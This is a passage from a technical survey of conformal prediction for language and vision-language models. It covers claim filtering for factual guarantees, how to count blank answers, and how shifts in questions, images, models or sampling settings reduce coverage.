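At α = 0.1, the filter would use the ninth threshold, 0.90, and keep only one of the four claims. At α = 0.05, nine calibration answers are too few for a finite threshold, so the filter would remove all four claims. The empty answer would still satisfy the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

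Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two methods by treating a statement as the set of all more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents all statements that name a specific birthplace in Kentucky. Removing details enlarges this set, so it is more likely to include the truth. The argument assumes that the program joining the remaining claims neither adds nor drops any.

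They tested the method on answers from GPT-4, which also split the answers into claims, scored the claims and rejoined the ones that were kept. They labelled answers to 50 prompts by hand for each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (search-engine queries) and MATH (competition problems). The most useful score was the number of times a claim reappeared in five further answers to the same prompt. Only about a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On the other two datasets, about 75% of answers were already free of false claims. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

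Across random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, the share of filtered answers with no false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This spread is expected with such small samples, since the variance formula for measured coverage predicts 8 points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target.

### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

Using the same threshold for every answer can remove nearly all of one answer and leave too many errors in answers on obscure topics. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses both problems by varying the threshold with the prompt and the answer.

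The ordinary threshold is roughly the constant that minimises a penalty over the calibration answers. The penalty is 1−α per unit when the threshold is too low for an answer and α per unit when it is too high. With α = 0.1, the penalty for being too low is nine times as large, which pushes the constant up to about the 90th percentile. Cherian and colleagues replace the constant with a function of chosen features, such as the topic. If the features indicate which groups an answer belongs to, the guarantee holds within each group.

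The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia. It allowed up to three false claims per biography because the claim scores were too weak for a stricter standard. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often the person's Wikipedia page was viewed. The adaptive threshold kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by removing more claims about little-known people and fewer about famous ones.

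The same paper also varies the error level, choosing one for each medical question that is intended to keep at least 70% of the claims. The method then reports the resulting probability that no false claim remains, so the reader can see how strong the guarantee is. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly the whole answer. A 63% guarantee kept almost all of it, but is too weak for a medical decision. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, meaning that among answers given a probability of 70–80%, about 70–80% were fully supported.

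Better scores let the method keep more claims without weakening the guarantee. At a fixed 90% target, a learned combination of four scores kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone. In these medical experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and some of the reference answers were themselves written by an LLM. The result is therefore less certain than one based on doctors' labels.

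*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) filters claims with scores from several LLMs and calibrates separately for each group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses uncertainty scores, so it records the highest threshold at which all remaining claims are correct.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same kind of adaptive threshold to whole answers. Their method samples several answers and returns a set that should contain at least one correct one, with a looser threshold for harder prompts. It doesn't remove claims from the answers.

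One experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with five answers per problem drawn from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and a coverage target of 95%. Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups was 79.9% with a single threshold and 88.5% with the adaptive method, which also reduced the average set from 4.73 answers to 2.35. However, returning only the top-ranked answer gave 86.5% coverage in the worst group and 96.4% overall, so the adaptive method gained two points in the worst group but returned more than twice as many answers.

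The most compact variant also missed its overall target on TriviaQA, with 76.2% coverage against a target of 80%. The proof covers the full set of answers that pass the threshold, but this variant drops some of them, which probably explains the shortfall. A second variant, which keeps the full set and uses a stricter error level, reached 80.1%.

### Steps that depend on one another

Filtering claims one at a time works for a biography, where most facts stand alone, but it can remove steps that the rest of a proof depends on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes that in a proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" relies on the earlier step "p² = 2q²". If the filter removes the earlier step, the later one is still true but no longer justified.

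*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires "coherent factuality", which means that a reader must be able to deduce each remaining claim from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. What counts as background knowledge depends on the question, since a proof cannot assume its own conclusion.

GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. At each possible threshold, the method removes the claims that are too risky and any claims that depend on them. Unlike ordinary filtering, it can remove a whole branch of the argument because of one risky claim. Calibration finds the threshold at which the remaining text is coherent and correct often enough.

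On problems from MATH and FELM, another benchmark, the method met a 90% target under this stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the claims. Ordinary filtering, calibrated without the graph, missed the same target. The method's weak point is the graph, because GPT-4o may miss dependencies, although Rubin-Toles and colleagues found its graphs good enough in practice. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the approach to scientific text.

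### Checking claims about an image

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies claim filtering to generative VLMs. In its method, ConfLVLM, the VLM describes an image, a language model splits the description into claims, and a filter scores each claim against the image.

The score can come from the VLM itself, for example by comparing the probability of the claim's words with and without the image. If the image barely changes this probability, the claim may be based on what usually appears in such scenes rather than on the image. A small separate model such as CLIP can also provide the score by measuring how closely the claim matches the image.

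Errors have different weights. In a description of a scene, an object that isn't there costs 3 points, and a wrong colour, number, position or action costs 1. The user sets a tolerance, λ, and the method guarantees that the total for the remaining claims is at most λ with probability at least 1−α. A tolerance of zero allows no errors. Li, Yan and colleagues used three tasks with 500 images each:

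| Task | Models | External scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from MSCOCO | LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-vision, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, GPT-4o-mini | CLIP |
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | LLaVA-Med, CvT2DistilGPT2, MAIRA-2 | BiomedCLIP |
| Scanned invoices from SROIE | LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3.5-vision | LayoutLMv3 |

Coverage matched the target on all three tasks. Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs contained an error; after filtering at α = 0.1 with no tolerance for errors, about 10% did. (The abstract gives these as percentages of claims, but according to the results section, the 87.8% refers to whole responses.) The filter removed 95.3% of the false claims.

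It did so mainly by removing almost all claims. The published recall and F1 scores imply that the filter removed roughly nine in ten claims from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, and that only about 34% of the removed claims were false, compared with about 33% for a baseline that removed claims at random. With GPT-4o-mini, which makes fewer errors, the filter removed about eight in ten claims, and only about 5% of those were false, again much the same as at random. These are estimates from rounded averages, but all four models show the same pattern. The guarantee still held because it holds with any score.

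A higher tolerance keeps more text. For MAIRA-2's X-ray reports, raising λ from 0 to 3 cut the share of blank reports by more than half. But a claim that contradicts the radiologist's report carries a penalty of exactly 3 points, so this setting permits one such claim per report. A hospital would probably want a much larger penalty for that kind of error.

Scoring claims with a small separate model often worked better than using the VLM's own probabilities. Scoring with BiomedCLIP removed the fewest claims from MAIRA-2's reports at a given target, and scoring with LayoutLMv3 kept about 10% more of LLaVA-NeXT's invoice descriptions at α = 0.4.

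### How to count blank and uninformative answers

The share of text that survives filtering varies enormously between studies:

| Source | Answers | Share with no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, biographies | About 80% | About 50% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, search questions | About 90% | About 75% |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, maths | About 90% | About 90% |
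| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, medical questions | 90% | 24%, or 39% with learned scores |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Maths, coherent steps | 90% | At least 80% |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, photographs | 90% | About 10% (estimated) |

The rows differ in how the researchers split and judged the claims, but less text tends to remain after filtering when the original answers contain more errors. The usual measure, the share of filtered answers with no false claim, does not reflect this loss and counts a blank answer as a success.

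Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures that do. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives relevant documents along with the question. To isolate the effect of filtering, they assume the documents always contain enough information to answer the question.

Suppose a filter returns 100 answers, of which 40 are blank and 50 of the other 60 contain no false claims. The usual measure counts blank answers as free of false claims, so it gives 90%. The non-empty rate is 60%. The share of non-blank answers without a false claim, which Chen and colleagues call non-vacuous empirical factuality, is 50/60, or 83%. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this share, just as it doesn't apply to single-answer prediction sets taken alone.

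An answer can also be true but unhelpful. "Marie Curie was a person" is correct, but it doesn't answer a question about what she discovered. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question. If 75 of 100 answers have enough before filtering and 45 still do afterward, sufficient correctness falls from 75% to 45%. Conditional sufficient correctness includes only the answers that had enough before filtering, so it is 45/75, or 60%. This separates the filter's effect from the original model's failures.

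Chen and colleagues applied these measures to FActScore, using 601 people and their Wikipedia pages, and to subsets of about 1,000 questions each from MATH and Natural Questions. For MATH, GPT-5-nano wrote background material to serve as the retrieved document. At strict targets, the filters kept few of the true claims and left many answers blank, regardless of the scorer.

Giving the model the documents from the start consistently helped. For a subset of lesser-known people, Qwen3-4B with the person's Wikipedia page gave sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Filtering cannot produce this kind of gain because it adds no information.

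### Small checkers and large ones

Chen and colleagues compared LLMs prompted for a score with entailment models, which are small networks trained to decide whether one text supports another. They used a 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa to compare each claim with the whole document, and a 356-million-parameter version of RoBERTa to compare it with each sentence.

The LLM scorers worked better when prompted for a number than for true or false, and averaging five scores helped. Prompting the model to reason step by step or highlight evidence gave no consistent benefit. Larger models weren't consistently better either. Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers about as well as Qwen3-32B on all three datasets, although larger Llama models did better on FActScore.

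The small whole-document entailment scorer matched or beat the LLM scorers on FActScore, but on MATH the LLM scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers blank. This may be because a mathematical step can be correct even if no sentence in the background material supports it.

The saving is large, though smaller than the headline figure. For 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Chen and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as follows:

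| Scorer | Operations | Compared with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 times |

They say DeBERTa needs over 100 times less compute than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates give a factor of 29. Averaging five LLM scores would widen the gap. Even a factor of 29 matters, because the system has to score every claim in every answer.

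### When the claims change after calibration

Chen and colleagues also tested calibration on claims that differ from the ones being filtered. They filtered answers from three small open-weight models, using thresholds calibrated either on the same model's answers or on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. When the thresholds came from the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers with no false claim often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH.

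Some entailment scorers stayed at or above the target with Qwen3-4B, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. The calibration sets had only about 50 examples, so some of the variation is due to chance. The model was also not the only difference. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while GPT-5-nano labelled the new ones, and GPT-4 had answered without documents. The test shows that an old calibration set can fail, but it can't identify which of these differences caused the failure.

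A second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote these "distractors" and kept only those it classified as claims it might have produced itself. The share of fully correct answers fell further below the target as the proportion of distractors rose, on all three datasets and with all three scoring models. On MATH, the share fell quickly even with 10% distractors, perhaps because a changed digit is hard to spot.

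The guarantee is so sensitive to added errors because an answer fails if even one false claim passes the filter. Suppose a filter leaves no false claims in 90% of answers, and someone then replaces four true claims in each answer with false ones. If the filter has a 90% chance of removing each new false claim, independently of the others, only 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or 59%, of the answers will be free of false claims.

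Adding enough distractors to the calibration data as well restored the guarantee. When the test answers contained 25% distractors, including 10% in the calibration data was not enough, but including 25% brought the results back to the target. However, the threshold became so strict that far more answers came out blank, most of all on MATH, because the scorers could not distinguish distractors from true claims well enough to remove only the distractors.

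### What defenders of claim filtering can answer

Defenders of claim removal can reasonably argue that a blank answer is better than a false one. A blank answer works as an abstention, so the argument is good if a person can take over the question and the operator reports how often answers are blank.

Weak scores and old models, rather than the method itself, may also explain the loss of text. The increase from 24% to 39% of claims kept in the medical experiments supports this explanation, as do GPT-4's results on MATH. But a better model alone may not be enough. Only about one in twenty of GPT-4o-mini's claims about photographs was false, yet the filter still removed most of its claims because the descriptions were long and CLIP was poor at finding the errors. Improving the scorer is probably more urgent than improving the model.

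The guarantee never covered the failures under shift. An operator who changes the model should recalibrate on answers from the new one, and CoFact adjusts the threshold as prompts change. The distractor test is also harsher than ordinary use, since it inserts errors chosen to look convincing. Still, the operator has to notice any change without a warning from the filter.

Many of the labels are open to dispute. On 200 FActScore claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with one graduate student 76.5% of the time and with another 77%, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The model is therefore about as reliable as one person. Small errors add up when every claim in an answer must be correct. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the claims, about 18% of the ten-claim answers it passes contain a mistake.

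Studies also differ on which claims they count as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto accept subjective claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which filters answers that draw on several documents, accepts only claims that the documents support and counts irrelevant claims as errors. The same 90% target is therefore stricter in some papers than in others.

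Claim filtering has no good way to prevent harmful omissions. Suppose an answer includes the claims that adults can take a drug twice a day and that people with kidney disease should avoid it. If the second claim gets a low score, the filter removes it and leaves a true statement that could harm a patient. Li, Yan and colleagues explicitly exclude omissions from their guarantee. An operator could require the filter to keep or drop advice and its warnings together, much as coherent factuality does for the steps of a proof, but would first have to identify which warnings apply to which advice.

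## How a change in questions or images breaks coverage

A split conformal threshold stays fixed after calibration, so coverage on new questions is the share whose correct answer scores at or below that threshold. If 90% of correct answers scored at or below the threshold at calibration and 78% do in a new domain, coverage falls to 78%.

Let F(s) be the share of correct answers that score at most s among questions like the calibration ones, and G(s) the same share among the new questions. For a threshold q̂, the shift changes coverage by G(q̂) − F(q̂). A new domain can therefore look very different without changing coverage, as long as the same share of correct answers scores at or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a new topic raises the typical score of correct answers from 0.2 to 0.4. Coverage doesn't change unless more of those scores exceed 0.85. At α = 0.5, where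 the threshold might be 0.3, the same shift would reduce coverage sharply because typical scores would move from below the threshold to above it.

Coverage usually rises when questions get easier and falls when they get harder, because the model gives the correct answers to harder questions less probability, so more of their scores exceed the threshold.

Overall coverage can also hide a severe failure on part of the new data. If 70% of new questions resemble the old ones and keep 90% coverage, while the other 30% have only 50%, overall coverage is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. If the familiar questions also became easier and their coverage rose to 100%, overall coverage would be 85%, even though coverage of the unfamiliar questions was still 50%.

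### Calibrating on one exam subject and testing on another

Kumar, Lu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on an LLM in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). They tested LLaMA-13B, a model from early 2023, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. For each question they averaged the option probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, and built LAC sets at α = 0.1.

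Coverage was close to 90% when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject. It was about 83% when the calibration questions came from high school computer science and the test questions from business ethics. Coverage deviated less when related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology, shared a threshold.

A fall to 83% coverage is worse than it seems because the sets were large. With a threshold calibrated on business ethics questions, the sets for that subject averaged 3.4 options at a 90% target and 2.8 at an 80% target, so sets with 83% coverage probably held about three. Three options picked at random from four would include the answer 75% of the time. Large sets also limit how far coverage can fall, so it can fall further for a stronger model, whose sets hold one or two options.

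The evidence from this one pair is weak, however. Some subjects had only about 100 questions. For two subjects of that size, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about four points from chance alone. Sixteen subjects make 240 ordered pairs, so several could show a seven-point drop even if the subjects were equally hard. Researchers have since run such tests on 272 pairs to evaluate a correction called DS-CP.

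### Low coverage without a deliberate shift

More recent work on text shows that low coverage can have causes other than a shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) presents CONFIDE, a conformal method for BERT and RoBERTa. The models it tests are small, with 4 to 355 million parameters, and they label texts rather than generate them. For each label, CONFIDE measures inside the network how far a text is from the nearest training examples with that label, then divides this by its distance from the nearest examples with other labels. A low ratio means that the label fits.

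Coverage differed between labels on several standard benchmarks. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the smallest BERT model's coverage of "unacceptable" sentences fell to zero at every error level above 0.25, while "acceptable" sentences were covered more often than required. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, overall coverage looked valid, but the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", and coverage for those questions was poor. Using separate thresholds for each label helped on both benchmarks but did not fully solve the problem. On CommitmentBank, which has about 250 training examples, RoBERTa-large covered fewer than half of the "neutral" cases at every error level, even with separate thresholds.

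Vellore and Jha attribute these violations to a failure of exchangeability, and name class imbalance and input drift as likely reasons. But imbalance alone doesn't break exchangeability. If "false" answers are rare in both the calibration and test data, the marginal guarantee still holds, although coverage may differ between labels. Low coverage under label-specific thresholds needs another explanation. It could come from drift between the parts of a benchmark, or from the search over network layers and other settings if that search reused labelled data. In a class with very few examples, some of the shortfall may also be chance.

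When coverage differs between answers, overall coverage can fall if the mix of answers changes. Suppose 60% of answers are "true", with 97% coverage, and 40% are "false", with 79.5% coverage. Overall coverage is then 90%. If the user's next batch has 20% "true" answers and 80% "false", overall coverage drops to 83%, even though the model is no worse on either kind of question.

Coverage can also fall short for LLM judges, which are models that rate text written by other models. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. They split each dataset in half at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. Most methods came close to the target for summaries. On four small sets of reasoning problems, however, one method, which estimates a histogram of likely ratings, covered only 69% to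 79% of the human ratings when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

Each dataset had its own calibration, so a shift from summaries to reasoning does not explain the difference between these figures. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets, with about 200 examples each, were too small. A small calibration set makes coverage more variable but does not lower the average, so size alone cannot explain an average of 69% over 30 splits. The method also fits a model of the ratings before it calibrates, and if both steps used the same examples, the intervals would be too narrow. Low coverage on a new domain is therefore evidence of a shift only if the same code reaches its target on the old domain.

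Rounding the ends of each interval to the nearest possible ratings raised coverage, in one case from 86% to 96%. This adds some margin, but it doesn't guarantee coverage if the texts change.

### From photographs to sketches

The most detailed evidence concerns images. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP and two similar zero-shot classifiers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated each model on half of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and checked it on the other half. They then kept the thresholds and changed the images:

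- **ImageNet-V2** has newly collected photographs of the same classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has about 50 sketches of each class.
- **ImageNet-R** has renditions, such as paintings and cartoons.
- **ImageNet-A** has ordinary photographs that its makers selected because a classifier got them wrong.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contain only 200 classes each, so for these tests Sharma and Dutta calibrated on photographs of the same 200 classes. With APS and a 90% target, coverage was as follows:

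| New images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The visible difference between two sets of images is a poor guide to how much coverage will fall. Coverage held up much better on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on the photographs in ImageNet-A, even though a painting looks less like a photograph than another photograph does. This is because the median score of the correct label barely moved on ImageNet-R but rose on ImageNet-A. The rise was 0.087 for CLIP, 0.172 for SigLIP and 0.272 for OpenCLIP, and coverage fell least for CLIP and most for OpenCLIP. Across nine models of different sizes, a larger rise always went with lower coverage on ImageNet-A. This follows almost by definition, since coverage is the share of correct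 labels with scores below the threshold.

Calibrating on the harder images reverses the error. These are the results for CLIP, with the calibration images in the rows and the test images in the columns:

| Calibrated on | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.9% | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 91.0% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Sketches | 92.9% | 91.9% | 90.1% |

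A user could exploit this by calibrating on harder images than they expect to see, which would make the prediction sets larger. But they would have to know beforehand which images are harder for the model, and the renditions example suggests that judging this by how the images look is misleading.

### Why APS loses less coverage than LAC

APS lost slightly less coverage than RAPS and much less than LAC. Averaged over the three models and four new image sets, coverage was 84.2% with APS, 81.8% with RAPS and 69.8% with LAC. On ImageNet-A, LAC covered only 29% to 45% of the images.

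A likely reason is that APS sets grow when the model spreads its probability over more labels. Suppose a blurred image leads a model to give ten labels about 10% each. A LAC threshold of 0.85 requires a probability of at least 15%, so the set is empty. An APS threshold of 0.90 adds labels until their total reaches 90%, so the set holds about nine. With the threshold unchanged, CLIP's average APS set grew from 11.5 labels on photographs to 26.7 on sketches.

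This adjustment fails when the model is confidently wrong. If it assigns 95% probability to a wrong label and 1% to the correct one, the correct label's APS score is at least 0.96, which is over the threshold. ImageNet-A is full of images that mislead classifiers, which may be why APS did so badly there.

Prediction sets also grew when images were heavily damaged, but not enough to maintain coverage. Sharma and Dutta added noise, blur and JPEG compression at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the harshest, average APS coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. Under the strongest noise, SigLIP's sets contained the correct label for only 53% of images. The three models' sets then averaged between 146 and 271 labels, which made them too large to use as well as unreliable.

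Zero-shot classifiers allow another kind of shift, because the user can add labels after calibration. With LAC, this can push the correct label out of the set. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.20 and needs 0.15 to be included. If new labels take 30% of the total probability, the correct label falls to 0.14 and drops out. APS adds up probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one, so new labels that rank below the correct one do not push it out. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated with 250 labels and then added 750 wrong ones, LAC's coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80%, while APS lost at most 3.7 points.

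### SigLIP's independent scores

APS assumes that the label probabilities add up to one. SigLIP's don't, because it uses a sigmoid function to score each label's match to the image separately. An image can score highly on several labels or on none.

Suppose the APS threshold is 0.90 and an unclear sketch's best label scores 0.20, while the scores of all 1,000 labels add up to only 0.40. The running total never reaches the threshold, so every label enters the set. Sets built from SigLIP's own scores averaged 568 labels on ImageNet photographs, 721 on ImageNet-V2 and 940 on sketches. Coverage on sketches was nearly 99% because the sets contained almost every label, so it isn't evidence of robustness to the shift.

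The conformal guarantee still holds for such scores if the images don't change, but the sets are too large to be useful. Applying the softmax to SigLIP's raw scores makes the probabilities add up to one and cuts the average set on photographs from 568 labels to about five. The rank penalty in RAPS also helps. LAC avoids the problem because it never adds up probabilities across labels. SigLIP's APS figures in the tables and comparisons above use the softmax version.

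### Classes with no coverage at all

Coverage on sketches was 86% overall but varied widely between classes. For each of the three models, between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and in the worst class the sets never contained the correct label.

With only 50 sketches per class, some classes will have low measured coverage by chance. To find out how low, Sharma and Dutta simulated 1,000 classes that all had a true coverage of 90%, recorded the lowest measured coverage, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest coverage fell below about 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations. Even one class below this level would therefore be surprising, and the real data had 100 to 120.

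The general drop to 86% cannot explain the result either. If every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one class in 1,000 would measure below 70%. Coverage must have dropped mainly in particular classes.

Coverage was already uneven before the shift to sketches. The worst class had only about 20% coverage on the original kind of photograph, which the marginal guarantee allows. Across the new image sets, the average shortfall per class grew between two and ten times. In another test without any shift, CLIP reached 90% coverage overall on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, but only 18% for the worst model of car. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, almost no classes failed until Sharma and Dutta blurred the images. Blurring left 52% of classes below the floor for OpenCLIP and 18% for SigLIP. CLIP, whose probabilities are more spread out, was hardly affected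 and covered more than 90% overall.

Coverage tended to fail for the classes that the model could no longer recognise. Across the 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between coverage and accuracy on the sketches was about 0.7, where 1 would mean that the classes were in the same order on both measures. The prediction set contained the correct label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top label was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong.

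CLIP's top label was right for 48% of the sketches, which helped keep overall coverage fairly high. If its sets contained the correct label for 98% of those sketches and 75% of the rest, overall coverage would be 0.48 × 98% + 0.52 × 75%, or 86%.

Low accuracy only partly explains the poor coverage, because a class that CLIP always got wrong would still have 75% coverage if its errors were typical. In the failing classes, the correct label also had a median rank between five and nine, compared with first in the classes that the sets covered well. A model that is confident in the wrong label produces small sets, which leave out labels ranked that low.

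Larger models did not remove the problem. From the smallest to the largest version of each family, accuracy on sketches rose from 48% to 61% for CLIP and from 66% to 73% for SigLIP, but 10% to 13% of classes stayed below the floor. Changing the training data also made little difference. Across six models trained on different image collections, 10% to 15% of classes were below the floor, and the share was highest for DFN, one of the most accurate models.

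### Why an earlier study found APS fairly robust

*Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal scores across many vision models. According to Sharma and Dutta's summary, the study found APS relatively robust in marginal coverage. This result and the one it seems to contradict can both be right.

The two studies agree closely on average coverage. Sharma and Dutta also found that APS lost the least marginal coverage of the three scores they tested. APS can be "relatively robust" compared with other scores and still lose a lot of coverage on the hardest images. Coverage also depends on the model. On ImageNet-A, Fillioux and colleagues found that CLIP and MetaCLIP, a similar model, kept about 82% coverage, while OpenCLIP fell to 65%.

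Average coverage can also be good while some classes have zero coverage, as the sketches show. APS is a sensible default for marginal coverage, but its average doesn't guarantee coverage for each class.

### Why the photographs gave no warning

Sharma and Dutta tested whether an operator could identify the weak classes before using the model on sketches. They used four measurements from the original photographs: each class's coverage, its accuracy, the model's confidence, and the probability the model gave to the correct label. Each measurement's rank correlation with coverage on sketches was only between 0.06 and 0.19.

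This is probably because a sketch removes different clues from different classes. A model might recognise an orange in a photograph mainly by its colour and mistake a pencil drawing of one for a ball, while a drawing of a giraffe keeps its outline. Accuracy on photographs doesn't show which clue the model was using.

Unlabelled sketches don't solve the problem either, because they show how often the model predicts "orange" but not how often it fails to recognise an orange. If the model calls most oranges balls, the sketches it gets wrong are mixed in with its other "ball" predictions.

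The correlation may be weak partly because of noise, as each class had only a few dozen photographs. The result also covers only the four measurements, each taken alone. A predictor that combined several of them, or used the model's internal features, might do better, and Sharma and Dutta do not rule this out.

### Repairs that raised the average but not the worst class

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs on the sketches. For CLIP with APS, they report:

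| Method | Labelled sketches needed | Coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | No | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold per class from photographs | No | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| A threshold per group of similar classes | No | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | No | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| A threshold per class from sketches | Yes | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

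Setting a separate threshold for each class using photographs raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to over 50%. These thresholds didn't transfer to sketches, because the threshold a class needed on photographs had almost no relation to the one it needed on sketches. For CLIP, 55% of classes needed a higher threshold on sketches. Pooling similar classes gave each threshold more data, but only from photographs.

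Conf-OT, which adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches, brought overall coverage close to the target and roughly halved the average shortfall per class, but coverage for the worst class was still zero. Sharma and Dutta varied its settings and also ran the original implementation, and coverage for the worst class never rose above 2%.

Treating the model's top guess for each sketch as its true label and calibrating on those guesses made coverage worse, at 61% to 71% overall. The guesses are wrong most often in the classes that need a higher threshold.

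Raising the coverage target made CLIP's prediction sets impractically large and still left its worst class far below the target. At a target of 99%, worst-class coverage was only 2%, with an average of 140 labels per set. At 99.9%, it was 31%, and the average set held 453 of the 1,000 labels.

An operator can instead abstain on large sets. Keeping only sets with at most five labels retained 47% of the sketches for CLIP and 74% for SigLIP, with coverage of 88% to 90% on those images. No conformal guarantee applies to this selected group, and ranking the images by the model's confidence worked about as well. The method passes many hard images to a person instead of identifying them, which may be the right outcome.

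Only labelled sketches substantially raised the worst class's coverage, and many were needed. With five labelled sketches per class, every threshold is infinite, so every set contains all 1,000 labels. With ten per class, or 10,000 in total, the worst class had 41% to 46% coverage, and with 15 per class it had 50% to 55%.

Those low figures can occur even when calibrating on sketches works as intended. With ten labels per class and α = 0.1, a class's threshold is the largest of its ten scores, so the chance that its true coverage is below 50% is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. Among 1,000 classes, about one should therefore fall below 50% by chance, and only more labels per class can prevent this.

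Checking average coverage on new data takes far fewer labelled examples than checking coverage for each class. In a random sample of 100 labelled cases, chance moves the measured coverage by about three points, so a drop from 90% to 78% would be clear. Detecting a drop to 86% with similar confidence takes around 900 cases. But a random sample of 900 sketches from 1,000 classes would leave many classes with no examples. An operator who cares about particular classes, such as a dangerous disease, should therefore collect labelled examples of those classes first.

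## How a change in the model, its settings or the wording breaks coverage

A nonconformity score depends on the question, the model's weights and their numerical precision, the sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt. Changing the model, its settings or the wording after calibration can lower coverage, even when the subjects, images and correct answers stay the same.

Restoring coverage after such a change usually takes less work than after a change in the questions, because the old labels still hold. For multiple-choice questions, the operator can run the calibration set through the changed system and compute a new threshold. Open-ended answers need grading again, since the changed system may give different ones. The main danger is that the operator doesn't recalibrate because the change seemed too small to matter.

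### How temperature and precision move the scores

Dividing the logits by a sampling temperature below one piles probability onto the top option, as described earlier, while a temperature above one spreads it out. For the logits of the worked example (3.1, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.6), the LAC threshold of 0.85 gives these sets:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | A |
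| 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.05 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | A, B, C |

If the operator calibrates at a temperature of 1 and later lowers the temperature to 0.5, B drops out of the set, although the model still ranks it second.

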